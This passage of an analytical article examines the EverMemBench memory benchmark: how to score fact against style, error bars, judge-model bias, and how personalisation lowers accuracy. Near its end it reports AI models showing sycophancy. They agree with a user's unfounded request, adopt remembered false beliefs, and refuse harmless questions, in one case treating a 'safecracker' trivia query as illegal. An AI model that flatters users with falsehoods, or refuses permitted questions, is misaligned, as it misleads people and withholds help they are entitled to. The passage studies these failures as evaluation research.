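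Fei and colleagues identify three tendencies of language models that distort such estimates. They start from the nominal response model, which Bock published in 1972 for tests of people and which gives every option its own attractiveness at each level of ability. They add terms for a model's preference for certain positions, for what it falls back on when a question is too hard, and for how sharply it concentrates its probability on its most likely option. Rotating the options deals with position. Sharpness is harder to correct for because it scales *bf* and *bs* by the same factor, so a system with values of 2.8 and −1.2 may have the same preferences as A but concentrate its probability more sharply. The signs of the two numbers, and which is larger, are therefore safer to compare across systems than their sizes.

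This kind of calculation can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the false options are longer, a model's preference for long answers will lower *bf*.

### What 176 questions can show

EverMemBench has 176 style questions, and another 176 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a share *p* on *n* independent questions, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If A had the same shares on 176 questions, its intervals would be:

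| Score | Value for A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28% | ±6.6 points |
| Fact score | 80% | ±5.9 points |
| Style score | 35% | ±7.0 points |
| Persona-over-fact share | 12% | ±6.2 points |

The last row uses only 104 answers, since the key and FF don't count. A good system makes fewer mistakes, so its persona-over-fact share is less certain. For example, with five F1 answers and five F2 answers, the share is 50%, give or take 31 points.

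Hu and colleagues report intervals of ±5.4 to ±7.4 points for accuracy on the style questions, which is about what the formula gives for independent questions. But several questions may concern the same employee, and a system that is wrong about Ruiqing's style will probably get all the style questions about her wrong. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. If the 176 questions covered 44 employees with four questions each, and results for the same employee had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors would grow by 38%.

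Rotating the options also creates groups. Four rotations of 176 questions produce 704 answers, and treating these as 704 separate questions would make the standard error look half as large as it should. Averaging the rotations of each question first avoids this. The mistake may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

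#### Comparing two systems

Two systems that answer the same questions should be compared question by question, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose system C gets the fact right on 120 of the 176 questions and system D on 106, a difference of 8 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the margin on that difference is ±10 points, so D might be as good as C. But suppose the systems disagree about the fact on only 34 questions, of which C gets 24 right and D gets 10. Comparing them question by question then reduces the margin to ±6.4 points, which is smaller than the difference.

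McNemar's test uses the same idea. It counts only the questions that exactly one of the two systems gets right, and checks whether they split between the systems more unevenly than coin flips would. A split of 24 to 10 or more uneven happens by chance less than 3% of the time. The author can run the test once for fact and once for style, but needs stronger evidence when comparing many systems, because some differences will look convincing by luck.

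*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, close to the number of style questions here. The table gives the smallest difference between two models scoring near 50% that is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Same questions paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
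| Same questions paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging helps because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. Wang found that this randomness usually contributes more to the error in a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging may help less with a system that gives nearly the same letter every time. Miller warns against lowering a model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores, since this can change the average score and even increase the error.

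### Whether all mistakes should cost the same

A single number may still be necessary, for example when a company has to choose one system. Giving half credit for F1 and F2, since each is half right, would again leave A and B tied. The result is the average of the fact score and the style score, which is 57.5% for both systems.

Unequal costs break the tie. Let an off-style reply cost 1, a false one cost 4, and a reply with both faults cost 5. The average cost per reply is then

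1 × (1 − style score) + 4 × (1 − fact score).

A's total penalty is 0.65 + 0.80 = 1.45 per reply, and B's is 0.20 + 2.60 = 2.80. When penalties are added this way, A is better whenever the penalty for a false fact is larger than the penalty for a wrong style.

In workplace messages, a false fact usually does more harm than the wrong style, partly because it is harder to catch. Dana can see at a glance that a draft doesn't sound like her and fix it in seconds, but she may have to search the chat to discover that the day is wrong. The wrong style could reasonably do more harm in a speech for a friend's birthday, where the facts are few and the speaker will check them, or in dialogue for a fictional character.

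It is less clear that the penalty for both faults together should be the sum of the two separate penalties. A false reply in a strange voice may make Sam suspicious enough to ask again, so FF could do less harm than F2. In that case, the fact and style scores are no longer enough to calculate the overall penalty, because they don't determine how many of the false replies are F2 and how many are FF.

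The author should choose the weights before seeing the results, or it will be too easy to find weights that favour a preferred system. The author should also publish all four counts, so that readers with other uses in mind can apply their own weights.

### Scoring free drafts

People who use an assistant to write messages see drafts, not four options. Testers can ask the model for a draft and score it once for fact and once for style. The results fall into the same four categories as the options, and the same scores apply.

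Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a free draft can avoid the fact altogether ("Let me check and get back to you"), so the scorer needs a category for replies that state neither the true fact nor a false one. EverMemBench's instructions require a letter even when the model lacks the evidence, so its multiple-choice results can't show whether a model would have avoided answering. Free drafts also have no 50% chance level, because a model without the facts can invent any day of the week.

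Writing a reply seems to be harder for models than picking one. Du and colleagues found that the same models consistently scored lower when writing, though part of that gap could come from the grading, since a model graded the written replies.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes a scoring method that needs no grader. It measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and counts a loss when a distractor is more probable than the true answer. In a matrix, comparing the key with F2 this way would test the fact, and comparing it with F1 would test the style. But longer texts tend to be less probable, so the scoring would need a correction for length, and these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

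#### What a judge model adds in error

Most researchers have a language model grade free text, which can work well for facts. Hu and colleagues checked their judge against five human evaluators on 30 factual questions, and it agreed with them on 29 of the 30 answers from each of two memory systems. They report no such check for style. Even for facts, grading depends on the judge's instructions. Their judge accepts dates that are one day off, to allow for time zones, so it could count an F2 reply as a key by marking "Friday" correct when the meeting is on Thursday.

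Style is much harder to judge. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave judges a sample of someone's writing and two candidate texts. The best judge, GPT-4.1, identified the text by the same author 81% of the time. When a language model wrote both candidates but was shown the person's writing for only one of them, GPT-4.1 picked that one 68% of the time. This was not significantly better than the 63% achieved by BLEU, a simple count of shared word sequences.

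Suppose a judge is right 68% of the time about both in-style and off-style drafts. It would accept 68% of A's in-style drafts and 32% of its off-style drafts, so A's true style score of 35% would be measured as 45%, and B's 80% would be measured as 61%. The gap between the systems would shrink from 45 points to 16.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good drafts that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad drafts that it rejects. If people label a sample of drafts, both can be estimated, and then

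true score = (judged score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For A, this is (0.446 + 0.68 − 1)/0.36, which gives 35% again. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a small number. With 176 drafts and 200 human labels split equally between good and bad drafts, Lee and colleagues' formula gives A's corrected style score a 95% interval of about ±28 points. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the interval would still be about ±10. A judge model saves little work on a test of this size, because people who labelled all 176 drafts would get ±7 with fewer labels, assuming their judgements are reliable.

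An author also cannot safely measure the judge's errors on one system and apply the correction to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying a shared correction made the better model appear, with confidence, to be the worse one. Style could cause the same problem, because a judge that tends to accept friendly drafts will make more mistakes in favour of a system that is friendly to everyone.

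A vague instruction to the judge adds another bias. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge's personalisation rating rose from 0.81 to 1.78. Both ratings are very low on a ten-point scale, but the pretence should not have raised the rating at all. Spohn and colleagues recommend narrow questions about single traits, with neither end of the scale better than the other. For Ruiqing, the judge could say whether a draft is casual or formal and direct or indirect, and a program could count the emoji. The test author would then compare the answers with Ruiqing's profile, which the judge never needs to see.

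Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon* (unrelated to the memory test RECON), already score imitations of real people separately for style, intent and values before making an overall judgement. In a comparison of two imitation methods that excluded ties, their main judge preferred the new method 54.7% of the time, a judge from another company 52.1%, and two human raters, who saw only 100 pairs, 60.7%. All three results favoured the new method, but its lead over an even split differed by a factor of two or more depending on the judge. None of the three dimensions covers whether the reply is true, so a test of fact against style would need to have the judge score that separately.

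## What EverMemBench found

Hu and colleagues report the share of questions that each system answered correctly, but not how its wrong answers divided among F1, F2 and FF, so readers can't calculate a fact score or a style score from the paper. The best evidence about the wrong answers comes from three example questions, one each on style, skill and role, for which they name the usual error. Each time it was F1, the true answer that doesn't suit the person. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the design, in which F2 is the critical distractor.

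### Scores on style, skill and role

EverMemBench tested GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout, both from April 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. None of these models is current. Each answered with full context and through several memory systems. The revised paper covers Zep, Mem0, MemOS and MemoBase, and an earlier version also covered the research team's own EverMemOS.

| Model | Access to the chats | Style (revised paper) | Style (earlier version) | Skill (earlier version) | Role (earlier version) |
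|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full context | 67.0% ± 6.9 | 67.0% | 53.3% ± 7.5 | 68.9% ± 6.5 |
| | Four memory systems | 34.7–38.6% | 31.8–38.6% | 56.2–60.9% | 61.7–66.3% |
| | EverMemOS | Not included | 58.0% | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Full context | 39.2% ± 7.2 | 39.2% | 35.5% ± 7.2 | 38.3% ± 6.8 |
| | Four memory systems | 17.0–29.0% | 11.4–29.0% | 25.4–40.8% | 36.2–49.5% |
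| | EverMemOS | Not included | 30.1% | 34.9% | 45.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Full context | 27.8% ± 6.6 | 27.8% | 39.6% ± 7.4 | 42.3% ± 6.9 |
| | Four memory systems | 21.0–27.8% | 21.6–30.7% | 45.6–52.7% | 40.8–51.5% |
| | EverMemOS | Not included | 29.5% | 50.3% | 43.4% |

The ± figures are 95% intervals from Miller's formula for independent questions. For the memory systems, the same formula gives intervals of about 5 to 8 points either way.

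Gemini 3 Flash with the full history scored highest on the style questions but missed a third of them. Llama 4 Scout scored 27.8%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-4.1-mini scored 17.6% with no history, so the memory systems in the revised paper added between 0 and 11 points.

The two versions of the paper differ. The earlier one ranked the team's own product, EverMemOS, against its rivals, and EverMemOS had the highest average of the five memory systems with each of the three models. On style, its lead was large only with Gemini, where it scored 58.0% and the best rival scored 38.6%. With the other two models, it was within about a point of the best rival.

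The revised text still gives the memory systems' range on style as "11–58%". Those figures come from the earlier table, where MemoBase with GPT-4.1-mini scored lowest and EverMemOS with Gemini scored highest. The range in the revised table is 17–39%.

Some scores for the same system and model also changed. MemoBase with GPT-4.1-mini rose from 11.4% to at least 17.0%, while MemOS with Llama fell from 30.7% to at most 27.8%. The full-context scores on style stayed the same, so the questions probably did too, and the team may simply have rerun the memory systems. Differences of a few points between memory systems therefore don't mean much.

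### Later models and memory systems

At least three other groups ran EverMemBench between August and October 2026, and two of them report style separately.

*RippleMem* used GPT-4.1-mini again. The model scored 39.8% with full context, one question more than in Hu and colleagues' run. It scored 31.3% with the paper's own memory system and 30.7% with a rival system, RF-Mem. The published style scores for Zep, Mem0, MemOS and MemoBase are less reliable because they don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. For example, MemoBase's 15.18% would be 26.7 of 176 questions.

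Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Propose, Verify, Commit*, used a newer Alibaba model, qwen3.7-max, to test their own memory system, EGMemory, against several others.

| Memory system, with qwen3.7-max | Style | Skill | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGMemory | 32.4% | 58.0% | 71.4% |
| A-MEM | 52.3% | 34.9% | 45.4% |
| MemoryBank without forgetting | 51.1% | 28.4% | 46.4% |
| Mem0 | 36.4% | 29.6% | 37.8% |
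| MemOS | 17.0% | 23.7% | 21.9% |

EGMemory led on eight of the nine kinds of question in EverMemBench. On the ninth, style, it scored 20 points below A-MEM. Lu and colleagues suggest that a memory built around facts and decisions is less suited to diffuse signals such as style.

But their scores may not be comparable with Hu and colleagues'. A version of MemoryBank that gradually forgets old material got none of the 176 style questions right. If it had picked a letter every time, it would almost certainly have got some right by luck, so it must often have given no usable answer. This run counts failed answers as wrong, and an unknown number of them may be lowering the other scores too.

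*Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* reports the most recent run. Its memory system, T-MEM, scored 72.5% on the 541 profile questions with GPT-5.5 and 68.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini 3 Flash, given the full context, averaged 63.4% across style, skill and role, weighted by the number of questions. T-MEM's accuracy on style can't be worked out from its overall score, because the 392 profile questions it got right with GPT-5.5 could include anywhere from 27 to all 176 of the style questions.

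### What the facts alone would earn

A model that had every fact but made no use of style would score 50% on the style questions. Memory systems miss some facts, so without using style they would score lower. The 213 questions that each test recall of a single detail from the chats give a rough idea of how much lower.

Suppose a system knows the fact on a share *r* of the style questions, guesses the fact on the rest, and ignores style. Its fact score is then (1 + *r*)/2 and its style score is 50%, so its accuracy is (1 + *r*)/4. The table sets *r* to each system's score on the single-detail questions, as reported in the earlier version of the paper.

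| Model and access to the chats | Single-detail questions | Expected on style if it ignores style | Actual score on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full context | 97.7% | 49% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four memory systems | 49.3–68.5% | 37–42% | 34.7–38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full context | 83.6% | 46% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, four memory systems | 55.4–73.7% | 39–43% | 17.0–29.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, full context | 77.9% | 44% | 27.8% |
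| Llama 4 Scout, four memory systems | 52.1–71.4% | 38–43% | 21.0–27.8% |

Only Gemini with the full history did better than a model that ignores style. If it knew nearly all the facts, its 67% score implies a style score of about 68%. It would get that style score by recognising the right style on 36% of the questions and guessing on the rest.

With the four memory systems, Gemini scored about as well as a model with moderate recall and no ability to judge style would. With 60% recall, such a model would pick the key 40% of the time, F1 40%, and F2 and FF 10% each, so most of its errors would be F1.

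The other two models did worse than this, although the gap for GPT-4.1-mini with full context is within the margin of error. Something must have steered them away from the keyed answers, perhaps a bias toward neutral or longer replies, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

The estimate is crude because the single-detail questions require written answers, and the facts in the style questions may be easier or harder to find. Still, it shows that low style scores could come mostly from F1 errors, without any preference for a convincing voice over the truth.

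Counting the wrong answers of each type (F1, F2 and FF) would settle the matter. EverMind lists six public datasets. One of them, EverMemBench-Dynamic, contains the questions, but none is labelled as containing models' answers to those questions. The dataset called EverMemOS_Eval_Results was last updated in November 2025, before the benchmark appeared. Anyone can still get the counts by running a model on the 176 style questions and sorting its wrong answers by type.

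### The usual errors on skill and role

Every memory system chose F1 in the style example, Ruiqing's alarm question. The skill and role examples have the same pattern. Hu and colleagues don't label the options in those two examples as F1, F2 and FF, so the labels in the next two tables are inferred from the text of the options.

#### Marquez or Amundsen

Jie Gu has just joined a project called the Data Asset Catalog. His boss has asked him to look into data lineage (tracking where data comes from and how it changes) and metadata collection. He asks the assistant what he should recommend.

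| Option | Recommendation | Source | Language | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Marquez, which fits the team's existing Spring Boot software | Existing open-source tool | Java | Key |
| A | Amundsen, run as a separate service because it uses Python | Existing open-source tool | Python | F1 |
| B | A real-time system based on the team's Flink software | Built in-house | Java | F2 |
| D | A quick prototype using Faust and FastAPI | Built in-house | Python | FF |

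In a January chat message, the project lead, Mingzhi Li, named Marquez and Amundsen as open-source tools the team had looked into. In a February message, he wrote that a report leaned towards Java and Spring Boot for the project's backend. Jie's profile lists Java as a strong skill and doesn't mention Python.

Most systems that got this question wrong chose Amundsen. Hu and colleagues think the models were following its reputation in the industry and ignoring who was making the recommendation.

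But the question doesn't test only knowledge of Jie's skills, because Amundsen is a poor fit both for him and for the team's preferred software. A model could choose Marquez because of Mingzhi's February message without knowing anything about Jie. A model that chooses Amundsen may have missed that message, in which case its error is partly about the facts of the project.

#### Developer or tester

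Yutong Song has heard that the team recently solved a problem with inaccurate data on its large dashboards. Her manager wants a summary of the case and some ideas for systematic improvements. She doesn't mention her job in the question, but her profile describes her as a frontend and full-stack developer.

| Option | Account of the case | Suggested improvements | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
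| C | The team found and solved the problem by cross-validation (checking one set of figures against another) | Map the data pipeline, add automated data checks, improve the design of the software interfaces | Key |
| D | Xinmeng Tian and Jiahui Zhao solved the problem by cross-validation | Write standard test cases, add them to the regression tests, update the testing documents | F1 |
| B | A slow calculation caused the problem | Speed up the database queries, add a cache, monitor response times | F2 |
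| A | A slow calculation caused the problem | Design performance tests and write a test report | FF |

Nearly every configuration chose D. Hu and colleagues offer two reasons. The term "cross-validation" suggests testing, and Xinmeng Tian, who reported the successful check, is a tester, so the messages a memory system retrieves are full of testing vocabulary. They add that a developer wouldn't propose maintaining a set of regression tests, which check that new changes haven't broken old features.

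That last claim is doubtful, because many developers write such tests as part of their normal work. The key also suggests automated checks, so the two options differ less than the labels "developer's view" and "tester's view" might imply. Option D also credits the two colleagues who did the checking, which makes it look better informed. A careful human could reasonably choose it.

### Whether skill and role are style

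Jie's experience with Java and Yutong's job are facts about them, not ways of writing.

The distinction matters in practice because a memory system can store a skill or a job title as a single entry. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* adds each speaker's department, title and rank from EverMemBench's profile table to the stored messages. A model with that information no longer has to infer from months of chat that Yutong is a developer, but it still has to work out what a developer would suggest, so the role questions test more than recall.

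Style also appears to be a separate ability. In the earlier version of the paper, Gemini's style score fell by 28 to 35 points when full context was replaced with the four rival memory systems, while its role score fell by only 3 to 7. Its skill score rose by 3 to 8 points, perhaps because it no longer had to find the relevant messages in a year of chat. EGMemory has the same profile, with 58% on skill, 71% on role and 32% on style. An average over the three groups can therefore hide a serious weakness in style.

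The two versions of the paper differ on how Hu and colleagues wrote the skill and role questions. In the earlier version, they describe using the matrix only for style, and they call the wrong options for skill and role "plausible but wrong" answers produced by chains of reasoning. In the revised version, they describe using the matrix for all three groups. The two published examples support the revised description, since each includes all four combinations of two accounts of the facts and two ways of fitting the person. Other skill and role questions may not follow this pattern.

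If the labels are right, F1 marks a true reply in the wrong voice in the alarm question, but in the other two questions it marks advice that fits the known events and overlooks a fact about the person. Only the alarm question, then, shows a model getting a person's writing style wrong.

### Why systems choose the neutral reply

Hu and colleagues attribute the error in the alarm question to the memory systems. All the systems found what Ruiqing had written about the alarm levels. Her messages also contained her catchphrase and emoji, but according to Hu and colleagues, the systems discarded these as noise and kept the technical content. The model then received a few dry fragments and fell back on the formal, impersonal tone of a standard AI assistant.

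The contrast between Gemini's scores fits this account. The model could use style when it saw the original messages, but it lost most of that ability when a memory system supplied its context instead. The later runs offer some support too. *RippleMem*'s memory system stores each event as a restatement that makes sense without the original conversation. EGMemory keeps the original messages, but it searches a rewritten version of them and normally shows the model that version. Both systems do well on facts and poorly on style.

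However, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Scout also did badly with full context, where no memory system could have removed anything. Either they did not detect people's habits in the long history, or those habits had little effect on their answers. The explanation therefore best fits a strong model with a memory system.

#### Too few of the person's messages

A memory system can preserve every emoji and still give the model little useful information. When a question is about alarm levels, the system searches for messages on that topic. Some will be by other people, and there may be too few by Ruiqing to show a pattern.

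*Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* reports results for two simple methods that retrieved up to 36 messages in their original wording. With GPT-5.5, they scored 42.0% and 52.3% on the profile questions. Hindsight, a system that organises memories by time and by the people and things involved, scored 66.0%. Keeping the original wording was evidently not enough for a good score. But these scores cover style, skill and role together, so Hindsight's advantage may have nothing to do with style.

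The two explanations require different fixes. If rewriting removes the style, builders should store the original messages. If the sample is too small, then for every question they should add a few dozen of the person's messages on other subjects.

#### The answer prompt

The instructions to the models may also favour F1. The multiple-choice prompt instructs the model to choose the best answer based only on the retrieved memories and, if several options seem plausible, the one "most strongly and directly supported by the memories". Neither the prompt nor Ruiqing's request mentions tone.

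In the alarm question, the key and F1 state the same facts, so the memories support them about equally. A model that follows these instructions has no clear reason to prefer a casual reply. In the role question, F1 arguably fits the instructions better because it names the people who did the work. A model that picks F1 could therefore be following the prompt's instructions about evidence rather than failing to model the user.

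This objection has limits, because the full-context prompt contains the same rule but Gemini scored 67% on style. The rule doesn't stop a strong model from using style when it has plenty of examples. It may matter more when the memories contain little evidence of the person's style.

Hu and colleagues argue that the problem lies in retrieval and not in any one model, because every combination of memory system and model made the same mistake on the alarm question. But all the combinations also used the same prompt, so we can't tell from these results which shared feature caused the mistake.

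#### The model that wrote the data

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the chats and the questions, and a newer Gemini model, Gemini 3 Flash, got the highest scores. A model may be better at recognising a style that a related model produced. If so, Gemini 3 Flash's 67% overstates how well it would recognise the style of real people.

This explanation isn't needed, though, because Gemini 3 Flash also did much better on questions unrelated to style. With full context, it correctly answered 45% of the questions about how long tasks took, against 7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 2% for Llama 4 Scout. It may just be better at using long histories. Also, qwen3.7-max, a model from another company, got 52.3% of the style questions right with A-MEM. The family effect remains possible, and testing it would require chats written by people or by several different models.

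#### Separating the causes

An experimenter could test the first three explanations by giving one model the same 176 style questions under different conditions:

- the memory system's notes, as now;
- the original messages from which the system made those notes;
- the original messages plus 20 others by the same person;
- each of these again, with an added sentence asking for the reply that this person would send.

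If the original messages alone reduce F1 answers, rewriting was a cause. If F1 answers fall only when the model gets 20 more messages, the sample was too small. If the added sentence has a large effect under every condition, the prompt caused the problem, and developers could fix much of it without changing how their systems store memories.

### Where false answers won

Some EverMemBench questions have the opposite result. In two published examples about applying a team's rules, most systems chose a plausible falsehood.

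In the first, a user wants to build a new alert dashboard with Zustand, a tool for managing data in web applications, because the team's usual tool, Redux Toolkit, is too slow to work with. The user asks the assistant to record that choice.

| Option | Response | Stated reason | Is the reason true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (key) | Advises against Zustand | The team adopted Redux Toolkit as its standard | Yes |
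| A | Advises against Zustand | A frontend architect prefers another built-in tool | No |
| B | Agrees | The project lead lets developers choose for themselves | No |
| C | Agrees | A meeting on 15 June approved a trial of Zustand | No |

In the chats, a developer chose Redux Toolkit on 30 May, the project lead did not object, and by 5 June the tool was in use and documented. Yet 76.0% chose B and 5.3% chose C. Hu and colleagues say the systems "fabricate organisational consent", though more precisely, they accepted a fabrication already in the question.

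The second example concerns an urgent defect in a program that gives investment advice. The rules for such defects changed over time:

1. On 14 May, the team adopted a standard procedure for urgent fixes.
2. On 30 June, the project lead ordered that defects of this kind trigger a special emergency plan, called PROC_OVERRIDE_RED_V1.
3. On 10 July, a colleague explained what the plan involves: return to the last stable version of the program, then start a separate branch for the repair.

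The correct option gives these steps but not the plan's name. Option B, which 90.3% chose, names the plan but invents the steps. All the memory systems had found the message that names the plan but missed the one that defines it.

Hu and colleagues don't say how many answers these two percentages are based on. The examples are also harder than most. Using the four rival memory systems, Gemini correctly answered 82 to 87% of questions like the first example and 78 to 85% of questions like the second. When the models received the relevant messages directly, they correctly answered 97 to 99% of questions like the second, but Hu and colleagues report that the error about the emergency plan still occurred.

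These results are consistent with the F1 errors. The options in a rule question all sound alike, and none gives a true answer in the wrong style. A system that lacks the deciding fact has to choose among plausible claims.

In the alarm question, by contrast, the systems had found the fact, so they could reject the two false replies and only had to decide on the tone. In both cases, the models chose an option that matched what the memory system had given them. Whether that option was true depended largely on which messages the system had found.

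In the dashboard question, the false option B also tells the user what they want to hear. Options B and C both agree to Zustand, and together they received 81% of the answers. The systems may not have had the message about Redux Toolkit, or they may have gone along with a confident request. A second version of the question, where the user asks neutrally which tool the team has approved, would help separate these explanations.

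## Whether fitting the user costs accuracy

Going along with a user, as the systems may have done in the alert-dashboard question, is only one way that fitting answers to a person can reduce accuracy. Three such ways are easy to confuse because researchers often study them together as effects of personalisation.

| How the assistant fits the user | Example of the mistake |
|---|---|
| *Imitation*: it sounds like the user | Sam asks about the meeting, and the assistant drafts "Friday now. Same room." because that sounds like Dana. |
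| *Agreement*: it adopts the user's beliefs | Dana once wrote that planning meetings are always on Fridays. When she asks about the next one, the assistant tells her Friday. |
| *Invention*: it makes up facts about the user | The assistant drafts "Thursday now. I'll be late, school run." Nobody has ever said that Dana has children. |

Test authors write F2 to catch the first mistake. The tests that follow don't measure F2 errors directly, because they never make a model choose between a false reply in the user's voice and a true reply in another voice. But they show how far information about a person can lower a model's accuracy, and when.

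### Answers in the style a user prefers

The test closest to imitation is PERG, which Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. It takes multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and popular misconceptions, and adds a user's stated preference for how the answer is written. An answer passes only if it is correct and follows the preference.

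In one example, the task was to find the integer that gives 277 when multiplied by four and added to five. Mistral 7B, a small open model, worked through the steps and correctly answered 68. When the user preferred concise answers, the model skipped most of the working and answered 62.

Okite and colleagues tested fourteen models. Their main measure, the *breakage rate*, is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when a user preference is added to the prompt. It ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for Mistral 7B. But almost any change to a prompt turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the breakage rate counts only the answers that become wrong.

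A second measure, *performance variation*, counts both lost and newly correct answers. It is the share of questions answered correctly in only one condition, among all those answered correctly in at least one. If *b* is the breakage rate and *v* the variation, the ratio of newly correct answers to originally correct ones is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *v*) − 1. The last two columns use this formula and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

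| Model | Breakage | Variation | Newly correct | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5% | 15% | 4% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 34% | 12% | 14% |

The stronger models therefore lost about two correct answers in a hundred. Some of those losses came from responses that didn't name an option letter, which the scoring requires, rather than from false answers. Okite and colleagues found that models given a preference to follow were less likely to name a letter.

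Irrelevant preferences also did about as much damage as relevant ones. Llama 3 70B had a breakage rate of 5.6% with a relevant preference and 5.5% with irrelevant ones, which came from domains such as travel and shopping. A preference about hotels, for example, gives a model nothing to fit when it answers an arithmetic question, so much of the harm probably comes from distraction rather than from sacrificing accuracy to suit the user. Of the five models tested this way, only Janus 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained on preferences, had a much higher breakage rate with irrelevant preferences.

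PERG is more relevant to free drafts than to F2 answers. A model writing tersely for Dana might skip a step in working out the date, just as Mistral skipped the algebra, but a model choosing among four finished replies can reason at any length.

### Who is asking

Users also describe themselves, which shouldn't change the answer to a factual question. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a first-person description before questions from five datasets and gave them to six models. Some descriptions fitted the question and others were random, so a question about a pioneer of chronobiology could come from a trainee in that field or from an aspiring shipbroker.

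| Model and dataset | No description | On-topic description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3, trivia | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, trivia | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, trivia | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3, biomedical research | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, biomedical research | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, biomedical research | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

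User descriptions unrelated to the question lowered accuracy in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly. On-topic descriptions raised accuracy in 16 combinations and lowered it in 13, so they did no consistent harm. They usually helped on biomedical questions.

The researchers also sorted 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model said it didn't know the answer, though it could answer without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One user who described himself as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and the model replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities.

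These failures only resemble F2 errors, because the models mostly withheld the truth instead of stating a falsehood.

In only 35 of the 2,000 cases, the model took on the user's identity. In one of them, an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe, and the model replied that its own knowledge was focused on dentistry. Imitating the user reduced accuracy in this case, but the model made no false claim about the river.

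Descriptions of a user's attitude lowered accuracy more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 31.5% of a set of hard factual questions correctly with no description of the user, but only 14.5% when the user was described as credulous and 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical. A tendency to agree with the user can't easily explain this drop, because these users weren't proposing answers and the two opposite attitudes had nearly the same effect.

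### Remembered opinions as evidence

The evidence of harm is stronger when the assistant remembers a user's false belief. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether old conversations can cause *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with a user, when the user expresses no opinion in the current conversation. For example, a user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks neutrally whether it is.

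They tested two models on such factual questions, with no memory, with the full dialogue and with seven memory systems.

| Model | Access to past chats | Correct | Gave the answer that memory suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.1% | 27.4% |
| | Full dialogue | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| | Seven memory systems | 26.0–36.0% | 44.5–64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 74.3% | 18.7% |
| | Full dialogue | 61.7% | 32.7% |
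| | Seven memory systems | 56.3–63.4% | 32.0–42.7% |

DeepSeek gave the misleading answer 18.7% of the time even without memory, so some of those answers are tempting without any knowledge of the user, and the effect of memory is the increase above that rate. With the full dialogue, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 12.7 points and its rate of misleading answers rose by 14.0 points, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from a shift towards the user's view.

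In another task, the chats contained both the user's view and evidence against it. Results depended partly on what the memory system retrieved. With Qwen3-8B, the memory system LightMem retrieved only the user's view in 89% of cases, and the model answered none of those correctly. With Mem0, another memory system, the model's accuracy was 36% when it received both the view and the evidence, and 70% when it received only the evidence. This suggests that the user's view misled the model even when the evidence was present, although only about 3% of the questions were in the evidence-only group.

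Stronger models handle this conflict much better. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, which followed the evidence 97 to 100% of the time with three of five memory systems. With a basic search over past chats, GPT-5.6-sol followed the evidence 99.7% of the time, compared with 17% for Qwen3-8B.

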